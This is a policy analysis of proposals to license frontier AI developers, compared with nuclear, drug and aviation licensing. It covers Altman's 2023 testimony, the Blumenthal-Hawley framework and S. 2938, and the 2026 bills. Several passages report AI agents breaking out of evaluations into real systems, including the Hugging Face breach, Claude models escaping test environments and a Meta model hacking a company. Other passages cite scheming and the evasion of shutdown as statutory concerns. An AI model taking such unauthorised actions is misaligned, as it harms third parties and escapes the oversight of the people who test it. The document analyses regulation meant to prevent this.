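# Licensing frontier AI developers on the model of nuclear, drug and aviation regulation

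## What a licence controls and how a frontier model is built

A licence is government permission, granted case by case and revocable, for an activity that is illegal without it. In the United States a company needs one to build a nuclear reactor or sell a new medicine. Frontier AI licensing would extend the requirement to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, backed the idea before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. The law firm Pillsbury reported in its summary of the hearing that senators of both parties favoured a new federal agency for AI. More versions of the proposal have appeared since, and they differ in what a developer would need permission for and when. Much of the debate is about whether licensing would slow AI development, which depends on those details.

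### Five instruments

Registration is the lightest requirement a government can impose. A developer files facts about itself and its models, and the government keeps a register. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, liken it to ticking a box: officials can watch a limited set of activities and respond when something goes wrong. They can punish a company that fails to file, but they cannot decide whether it goes ahead. Even registration takes effort to enforce. Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, and Guha and colleagues cite a sample in which almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules, although penalties for late reports can reach thousands of dollars a day. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, counts a register of frontier models as legal infrastructure, which a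 government uses to make and apply other rules.

Disclosure rules require a developer to tell customers, researchers or the public things it might prefer to keep private, and leave them to decide what to do with the information. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as reproduced by AGORA, would, among other measures, require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety.

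In an audit, someone other than the developer does the checking. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under which outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each large developer. They would have to report certain grave and imminent risks within 72 hours. A bad report stops a developer only if someone with the power to act reads it and intervenes.

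A stop order halts an activity that was lawful until the order arrived. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of certain large AI systems after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic's draft is narrower because the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. Under both proposals, the developer can continue until an official acts, and the official needs a reason to act.

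A licence reverses that default. The developer may not begin until the agency agrees, so inaction by the agency amounts to a refusal. A staff shortage at a licensing agency therefore makes developers wait, whereas at an agency that relies on stop orders it lets them keep working. A scheme's label is a poor guide to which kind it is. Guha and colleagues give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which "registers" pesticides but is in fact licensing them, because it weighs the costs and benefits of each one first. Most serious proposals combine the instruments. Under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, companies would register with an oversight body, submit to its audits, and hold their licences on condition that they test models before deployment and report incidents.

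### Company, project and product

A company licence allows a firm to operate. Rep. Pramila Jayapal modelled her October 2026 framework on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business, a new federal authority would charter smaller ones, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. On its own, such a licence leaves the firm free to train what it likes between renewals, so Jayapal would also require federal approval of high-risk systems before release.

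A project licence covers a single undertaking, such as one reactor on one site. The natural project in AI is a training run, the computation that produces a model or trains it further. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for AI licensing that borrows mainly from aviation, would require a "Training Authorization" before any run above a certain size. The authorization would record the model's details, a timetable and the expected progress of its capabilities. The regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures.

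Product approval comes last, once there is a model to test. In the *Certified Safe* scheme, the regulator would draw up requirements during training, and the developer would run experiments after training to show that the model met each one. By then the regulator has far better evidence than it had before training, but the developer has spent most of the money, so a refusal costs it more.

Project licences and product approvals are both forms of approval regulation, in which an agency must judge evidence about a particular project or product before it may go ahead. A company licence can instead depend on the firm's management. These distinctions are not strict. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, points out that a government could license only deployment and still regulate training, by making the deployment licence depend on how safely and securely the developer had trained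 the model.

### Reactors, medicines and aircraft

A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds a commercial reactor. Under the older of the NRC's two main procedures, the company gets a construction permit, for which the law requires a public hearing, and later an operating licence. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined licence that covers both, but the plant can run only after the NRC verifies that the company has completed specified inspections and tests. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the agency may let some site work start early if it doesn't affect nuclear safety and the company restores the site should the permit fail. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new rules for contested hearings, published in November 2026, which keep all three kinds of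 permission and usually put the more complex cases on an 18-month schedule. The NRC has also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, as Patel (2026) reported in July in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) largely leaves early laboratory work alone and steps in when a company wants to give a new drug to people. According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the company must file its animal study results, manufacturing details and a trial plan, then wait 30 days. It may then begin unless the agency has imposed a clinical hold, an order that a human trial may not start or must stop. The company doesn't need explicit approval, so this first check is a cross between a licence and a stop order. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, though it normally tries to settle the problem with the company first. The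 rules for selling a drug are stricter, because no drug may cross state lines commercially without an approved marketing application. *Certified Safe* puts the review of that application at six to ten months.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft before they enter commercial service. A manufacturer builds prototypes, tests them on the ground and in the air, and uses the results to earn a type certificate, the FAA's finding that the design meets its airworthiness standards. The agency then evaluates whether the manufacturer can mass-produce the aircraft safely and to the approved design, according to the FAA's *How it Works*. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which the agency may issue once it finds the aircraft eligible and in a condition for safe operation, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*.

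### The making of a frontier model

No step in AI development corresponds exactly to pouring a reactor's foundations or giving a drug to the first volunteer. Smith divides the work into hardware, training and deployment, with a possible licence at each stage, and LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* divides it in much the same way. In practice, developers go through more stages, and some of the hard cases for a licensing law fall between those three.

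Development begins with planning and securing compute (computing power). A developer decides how large a model to train and on what data, and obtains thousands of specialised chips, either in its own data centres or rented from a cloud company. The data centre itself could require a licence. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need one for the data centre, OpenAI would need another to train a model there, and OpenAI would apply for a third to deploy the model.

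Pretraining comes next and can last for months. The model starts as a huge set of random numbers, called weights. It processes an enormous quantity of text, predicting each next fragment, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. A project licence would most naturally come just before this stage. The regulator could also set hold points during pretraining, where work must stop until the regulator approves it or an agreed test is passed. Security is one reason to act this early, because the finished weights amount to a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* observes that a thief who copies it is in the same position as if he had trained the model himself.

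Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in subjects such as programming or mathematics, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers can repeat this process on an existing model many times, so there may be no obvious point at which a "new" training run begins. A law that requires permission for each run must therefore specify whether every round counts as one.

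Evaluation overlaps with the other stages of development. Staff and outside testers measure what the model can do, including whether it could help someone make a weapon, and how it behaves when they try to make it misbehave. An agency that approves finished models would rely on this evidence, but in January 2024 Smith considered the science of evaluation "very much in its infancy". Testing can also be hazardous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's account of the Lieu bill, the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. A licence required only at release would have applied too late to prevent the breach.

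Internal deployment is a more ordinary case of the same difficulty. A developer can use a model for its own coding and research, including research on the next model, before any customer has access to it or without ever selling it. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment as the first challenge to its own scheme and gives internal use as the example. A law that defined deployment as sale to the public would not cover this use.

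A developer can release a model through a website or a programming interface and later withdraw access. It can also publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, after which anyone can download and modify them. Revoking the licence for such a model does not let an agency recall the copies. Even a model that stays on its developer's servers may not remain the one the agency approved. Guha and colleagues note that further training, better prompting and added software tools can raise a model's capabilities substantially after release.

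### Compute thresholds

No proposal would license every model. Hugging Face alone held more than 120,000 when Guha and colleagues wrote, so a law needs a test for which ones matter. The most common is a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation above which the rule applies. By a standard rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations for each weight in use and each fragment of text:

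operations ≈ 6 × weights × text fragments

Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion fragments of text takes about 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set that figure as a reporting threshold. *Certified Safe* noted in August 2024 that no model had yet crossed it.

A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, whereas nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist. But computation is only a proxy for capability. At the 2023 hearing Altman described both a threshold based on size and one based on capability, and according to Pillsbury he thought capability would work better. Guha and colleagues warn that improved methods let smaller models do what once took large ones, so a regulator might have to keep lowering the threshold. They also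 expect firms to design around it, as Nvidia did when it made slower chips that fell just below an American export limit. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, makes it harder to decide what computation to count. If the law counts only pretraining, a developer can stay under the threshold by shifting computation to the later stage. If it counts all training, a model may cross the threshold during a later round, when it already has users.

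Some proposals of 2026 also set thresholds in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems whose training uses more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. If the operator offers the system to others, the Act would apply only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As chips become cheaper, a fixed sum buys more operations, so a dollar threshold allows more computing before it applies, while more firms can afford to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. A revenue test also exempts a newcomer with a very capable model and few customers.

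### What it means to slow an industry

People who say that licensing slows an industry may mean any of four effects. The first is a one-time delay, in which every model arrives some months later but progress continues at the old pace. The second is a lower rate of progress, in which each generation takes longer and the delay grows every year. Which of these two a review causes depends largely on whether work on the next model can continue during it. The third is fewer entrants, because small firms cannot afford the application, even if the leading developer loses no time. The fourth is that some projects never start. This effect is the hardest to see, because a company that abandons an idea for fear of the regulator files no application and so does not appear in the agency's statistics on review times.

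Measuring any of these effects requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. A year-long review adds only two months of delay if the developer would have spent the other ten on the same tests anyway. Progress may slow after a new law because of the law, harder technical problems or a shortage of capital, so it would help to compare how the same technology fared in a country without the law. Counting entrants raises the same problem, because industries with high fixed costs tend to have few firms whether or not they need licences.

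A raw count of unfinished nuclear licence applications is weak evidence of how many projects licensing stopped. In an older overview of its work, the NRC noted that about 100 plants had begun the licensing process and not completed it "for various reasons". Some of those utilities may have given up because of the process, and others might have cancelled under any rules. Any comparison with an unlicensed industry also has to allow for accidents. A serious accident there can bring a sudden ban or frighten off customers for years, and a licence that prevented it would save time that would not appear in any record of delays.

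## From Altman's 2023 testimony to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first of a series of hearings on rules for AI. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Hawley, of Missouri, was the senior Republican. They heard from Altman, from Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had long criticised the technology's reliability. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the three witnesses wanted rather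 different rules.

Altman gave his fullest answer when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He would also set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Finally, he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. In effect, he wanted developers to need a licence for the project and then approval for the finished product.

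Altman was less clear about which models would need a licence. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how the scheme would work, he replied that nobody needed a licensing agency for what existing models could do. He wanted one for when developers approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across many fields, which he said might take a long time. By that answer, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would not have needed a licence. But when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to name capabilities that should trigger the requirement, he first suggested the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and then the ability to help create new biological agents. He had already told Hawley that the persuasive power of these models was one of his greatest concerns.

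He was also vague about timing. In his opening statement, he mentioned licensing both development and release. He described tests to Kennedy that would come before release, but told Hawley that a model should have to pass safety standards before training.

Marcus worried most about how many people would use a product. He proposed a safety review like the FDA's before a company released a product to 100 million people. The developer would have to make a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. He thought a company might first release a system to one million or ten million people to find problems on a smaller scale. After release, an agency would monitor products and have the authority to recall them. His example of a product that needed review was Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave AI models access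 to the internet and to source code. Outsiders had built it within weeks of OpenAI's release of plugins for ChatGPT. The example also shows that reviewing the plugins would have been hard, because reviewers would have had to foresee what outsiders would build next.

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under IBM's "precision regulation", the riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, including assessments of their effects on the public. She pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which sorts AI products by risk. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country should have an agency to regulate the technology, she said she didn't think so and conceded only that some tools might need a licence. Later she told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency. Hirono raised the main difficulty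 with IBM's approach, which is that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. A regulator who looks only at intended uses will struggle to sort such models in advance.

Some senators liked the comparison with nuclear power. Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence from the NRC, and he called a licence the simplest way to control AI. Senator Peter Welch made the same comparison, which Altman called a great analogy. Neither senator discussed how long it takes to license a reactor.

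When Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Altman named two. It might slow American industry so much that China or another country made faster progress, and it might burden startups and open-source projects with rules that only a company like OpenAI could handle. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus added regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to serve the firms it regulates. Hawley thought this usually happened to agencies and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

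### Altman's change of position

Altman's written testimony was more cautious than his answers to the senators. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. This wording allowed for registration alone, which would leave a developer free to proceed. He also wanted experts from many organisations to keep the safety standards up to date, and he asked policymakers to consider how to apply licensing globally. He noted that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. A licence that required the same work might have added little to that time.

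Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, had devoted the hearing to beating China in AI, and opened it by attacking even government guidance documents as a threat to innovation. In his opening remarks and written statement, both in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Altman asked for more data centres, chips and energy, and for policies that would let the United States repeat its success with the internet. He did not ask for licensing or a new agency. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, reported that he warned against letting ill-considered rules slow American AI.

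Altman went further under questioning. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to help develop standards. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," he replied, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). The other three witnesses all said yes. According to the blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman also said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Cruz described what the witnesses had rejected a little differently, saying in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* that all four had agreed a "heavy-handed" approach would be disastrous, a view that someone who favoured a light licence could share.

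Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders, including Altman. He had already warned about falling behind China in 2023, so that part of his position had not changed. His views on AGI are harder to reconcile. In 2023 he wanted a licensing agency because AGI might arrive. By 2025 he was confident it would arrive during President Trump's term and still expected it to bring new risks, but he no longer asked for the agency. thezvi guessed that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington. Critics have also accused him of only ever wanting protection from rivals, although in 2023 he had asked Congress to spare the smaller ones.

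### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework in September 2023, less than four months after the hearing. It was a short outline, and Blumenthal hoped to turn it into a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The first of the framework's five parts was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

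That body would register developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and developers of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Registration would be mandatory for both. The senators combined Altman's approach with Montgomery's, and by naming GPT-4 they went further than Altman had in his reply to Hirono.

An applicant would have to supply information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. In the text that AGORA reproduces, these conditions all concern how a company runs itself, and the outline sets no test result that a model must achieve. The senators suggested enforcement by state attorneys general as well as audits by the oversight body. Strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff were meant to limit the capture that Hawley had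 complained of in May. The framework also took up his proposal to let injured people sue.

The outline left most of the hard choices open. It had no compute threshold or list of capabilities to define a "sophisticated" model. It did not specify whether a company needed a licence before training or only before release, or whether each new model needed another one. It set no deadline for the oversight body's decisions, no grounds for refusing or revoking a licence, and no penalty for operating without one. It is therefore impossible to say whether the framework would have delayed developers once or slowed every new model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that licensing AI firms properly would first require definitions of the key elements.

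### What S. 2938 requires

On 29 September 2025 the same two senators introduced a bill that put testing ahead of licensing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy to give Congress test data on which to base later regulation.

The bill applies to any AI system whose training used more than 10^26 operations, the figure from Biden's revoked executive order. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The department could not lower the threshold on its own as training methods improved. The text leaves open whether reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

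A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including anyone who takes steps to start a training run. The definition could therefore cover a small firm that substantially modifies a very large open-weight model.

Section 4 requires each developer to participate in the programme and to give the department, on request, whatever it needs to run the programme. That may include the model's code, training data and weights, along with details of its architecture and training. The 2023 framework contained no disclosure requirement this intrusive. S. 2938 contains no rules on how the department must protect the weights from theft.

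The same section bans anyone who has not met both duties from deploying an advanced system. This resembles a licence because release is illegal until the developer has met them, but no official grants or refuses permission. A developer that takes part and supplies what the department asks for has complied, whatever the tests find.

The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. It would offer standardised, classified tests in which "red teams" as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies attack a system to find its weaknesses. It would give each participant a formal report on the risks and on safety measures, and recommend ways to contain dangerous systems. The bill sets no pass mark. If testers found that a model readily helped people make biological weapons, they could tell the developer and Congress, but the developer could still release the model the next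 day without breaking this law.

The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines very broadly. These incidents include threats to critical infrastructure, use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, "scheming", in which an AI system deceives its designers or operators, and loss of control. Read literally, the definition of loss of control covers any behaviour contrary to a system's instructions, which would include many everyday errors. That breadth does little harm in a data-gathering programme, but an agency that had to refuse licences on these grounds would need narrower definitions.

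The bill does not define "participate", so it is unclear how long the programme could delay a release. If developers only had to agree to tests that could continue after release, the delay could be close to zero. If the department required them to wait for the results, it could hold a model back for months without any formal power to refuse it. The bill also sets no separate start date for the duties, so on a literal reading they would apply before there was a programme to join.

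### Training and internal deployment

The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing an open-source model. The definition doesn't cover training or internal use. A company could therefore train a model of any size and use it to design the next one without breaching the ban.

The department could still ask for information during training or internal use, because a company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run. It could fine a company that refused, but could not order it to stop training or using the model. If the OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach exceeded the threshold, the department could have asked for its weights beforehand, but it could not have halted the evaluation.

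The definition is also ambiguous about models that customers use over the internet, because those models stay on the developer's servers. The senators presumably meant "outside the custody" of the developer to cover customers' access, since the ban would otherwise miss most commercial use of frontier models. But a company's lawyers could argue that the phrase refers to where the model itself is located.

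### The fine

Anyone who breaches either duty or the deployment ban faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. Over a full year the minimum comes to $365 million. Axios reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, that the company's revenue was running at close to that rate. The report relied on unnamed sources and OpenAI has not confirmed it. If the figure is right, the minimum fine would be:

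$365 million ÷ $70 billion ≈ 0.5% of annual revenue

At that rate OpenAI would earn $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. A developer that released a model a month before complying would risk at least $30 million in fines, which it might be willing to pay to beat a rival to market. For a startup with annual sales of $50 million, the minimum fine for a year would be more than seven times its revenue.

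The bill sets no maximum fine, so one much larger than the minimum could deter even the richest developer. But it contains no formula for choosing the amount, so a large company would have to guess how far above the minimum the government would go. The bill also has no provision for a court order or the seizure of a model.

### Licensing as a later step

The bill addresses licensing only as a subject for recommendations. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight of advanced AI. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements that draw on the test results. It must also outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that a permanent system would need. The programme must also develop options, which may include nationalisation, for preventing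 or managing artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds people in most fields and might escape their control.

There is a sensible case for this order, because the 2023 framework had no threshold and no required test results, and a year of classified testing could help Congress choose both. But developers could keep releasing models during that year and afterwards, until Congress passed a second law. The Secretary would have to update the plan annually, but no version would bind a developer by itself. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill authorises no money for the testing, despite Blumenthal's warning in 2023 about agencies without resources.

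The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on it in September 2026. By then, other members of Congress had proposed stronger powers, including one, proposed by Lieu, to shut systems down. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

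## The federal proposals of 2026 and what each would license

Congress already had several AI bills and drafts before it when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In March, Sanders (2026), the independent senator from Vermont, had introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a California Republican and a Massachusetts Democrat, covered the governance of frontier AI in its first title. The *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House bill that AIP (2026) lists under 15 June, would have created a new federal department.

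The breach, which happened during a test, gave such bills a concrete case, and AI companies soon disclosed more incidents that also happened during tests. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also got into four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from third-party evaluators' test environments and entered the real systems of three organisations. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it internet access. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track the pending oversight bills.

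The proposals that followed range from a ban to a voluntary promise. Only the first two in the table would require developers to hold a licence. Under the others, a developer can proceed without one until someone stops it, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would add a mandatory waiting period at one stage.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What needs permission | Who decides, and on what grounds | Sanction |
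|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | Development and deployment, after an initial pause; no permission possible for superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, under safety rules it would write | Up to 20 years in prison, ten-year bans from the industry, dissolution of the company |
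| National AI Charter Act framework (Jayapal) | AI companies, large and small | Doing business, and releasing high-risk systems | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new federal authority for smaller ones | No right to operate without a charter |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Frontier developers and their auditors | Auditing, which requires a licence | Suspension possible where there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension |
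| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Systems with over $100 million of training computation, subject to a revenue test if offered to others | Nothing | Department of Homeland Security, after a serious incident | Order to slow or shut down the system |
| Anthropic's October draft | Large developers | Nothing | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, if the harm would exceed $1 billion or 50 people killed or seriously injured | Court order halting the model |
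| Amodei's November principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Nothing, but a 60 to 90-day wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor | Public authorities, if the risk is unacceptable or safeguards fall short | Order blocking training, internal use or release |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Nothing | The companies, with an outside auditor | None in law |

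### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most demanding of these bills comes from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders' office announced it on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two introduced it three weeks later as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system that would replace the pause.

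The pause and the licences would apply to "advanced" AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines this as a system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the head of the new department would adjust every year. The initial threshold is a tenth of the one in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 100 billion weights would reach it after training on about 17 trillion fragments of text. The House bill would therefore cover the handful of leading companies and many of the developers behind them.

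During the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Existing products could apparently stay on sale. Read literally, the ban on modifying systems would also stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw. It could also affect a small firm or university that wanted to adapt a large open-weight model.

The pause would end only once the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. The president would appoint its secretary, so a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Congress could also prolong it by withholding the department's money.

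Press accounts differ on what a developer would need after that. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), mentions federal approval before deployment but not permission to train. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit requirement for any work on advanced AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a company would need authorisation to develop or distribute a qualifying model, and that the model would also need approval before deployment.

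Most likely the bill requires both permissions and the Associated Press reported only the second. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar describe model reviews to ensure "safe and secure development and deployment", and would have the department monitor frontier systems at every stage. That fits a permission to train, though the summary does not mention one explicitly. None of these accounts makes clear whether a developer would need a new authorisation for each training run or could hold one covering its work in general. A general authorisation would delay a developer much less. Wilkins adds that developers would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, so the department would not have to rely on what a company chose to send it.

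No licence would be available for superintelligence, which the sponsors have described in two ways. Their summary covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reposted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A lawyer could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the first description, but the second is harder to meet. Both also cover any system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

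The ban also covers warning signs. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, it applies to systems that can evade shutdown commands, carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, improve the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or improve themselves recursively. OpenAI's agents had shown in July that they could carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Casar put particular weight on recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Tom's Guide reports that it could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The department would so have to establish that a model had none of the prohibited abilities before licensing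 it.

The bill would penalise people as well as companies. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, forfeit assets and intellectual property, and face the bill's "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the cancellation of its charter. The threat of prison could deter executives at a rich developer that might treat the fines in S. 2938 as a cost of doing business.

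### Jayapal's charters

Under Jayapal's National AI Charter Act framework, which proposes bank-style charters, Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on the rest. That threshold is easy to apply to a company with a recent share price, but it reflects how investors value the business rather than what its models can do. A firm that sells scheduling software built on someone else's model might need the approval of Congress, while a small laboratory with a more dangerous system would go to the new authority. The largest companies would also depend on politicians. If each charter required an act of Congress, a frontier developer would need majorities in both chambers to stay in business, and the president could veto its charter.

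Ten years between renewals is a very long time in this field. A company chartered in October 2016, before OpenAI had built its first GPT model, would not have come up for renewal until October 2026. Her separate requirement for approval of high-risk releases would therefore provide most of the control over particular models. As Broadband Breakfast described them, neither requirement would have made OpenAI get permission before it ran the July evaluation.

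### Audits, waiting periods and court orders

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require a licence to audit frontier developers, but developers would not need government permission to train or release a model. The government could revoke the licence of an auditor that went easy on its clients, which gives it some control over the quality of audits. The bill also allows a suspension if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that could slowly make biological weapons easier to build might be catastrophic without meeting the requirement of imminence on any given day.

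Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would likewise let developers proceed until a serious incident allowed the Department of Homeland Security to intervene. The July breach of Hugging Face might well have qualified, but the department's order would have come after the agents were already inside.

Senator Cruz blocked another bill, which would have required developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before release. The wait would delay a developer that had finished its own testing, but it would be a licence only if an official could refuse the release when the 45 days ended. Like any rule tied to release, the requirement would not cover earlier tests or a model that the company keeps for itself.

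Anthropic's draft of October 2026 has the strictest test for intervention. Before halting a model, a federal judge would have to find that it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A judge hearing such a case after the July breach would have had to find that the next breach threatened harm on that scale. Reports from the draft's outside evaluators might give the Commerce Department evidence for its case.

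### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier, asking for considerably more than his company's draft contained. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail.

The first principle would require a risk assessment when a developer starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and before general release. Developers would also have to make serious incidents public. Under the second, the government or outside bodies it approved would test models and audit developers. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, further training or internal use under a clear procedure. A third would place independent evaluators inside each company, with nearly the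 same access as employees.

The fourth concerns recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. This resembles the FDA's 30-day wait before a human drug trial. It would also directly regulate internal deployment. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, though during that time it will still use a model for security and safety research if it judges the model safe for internal use.

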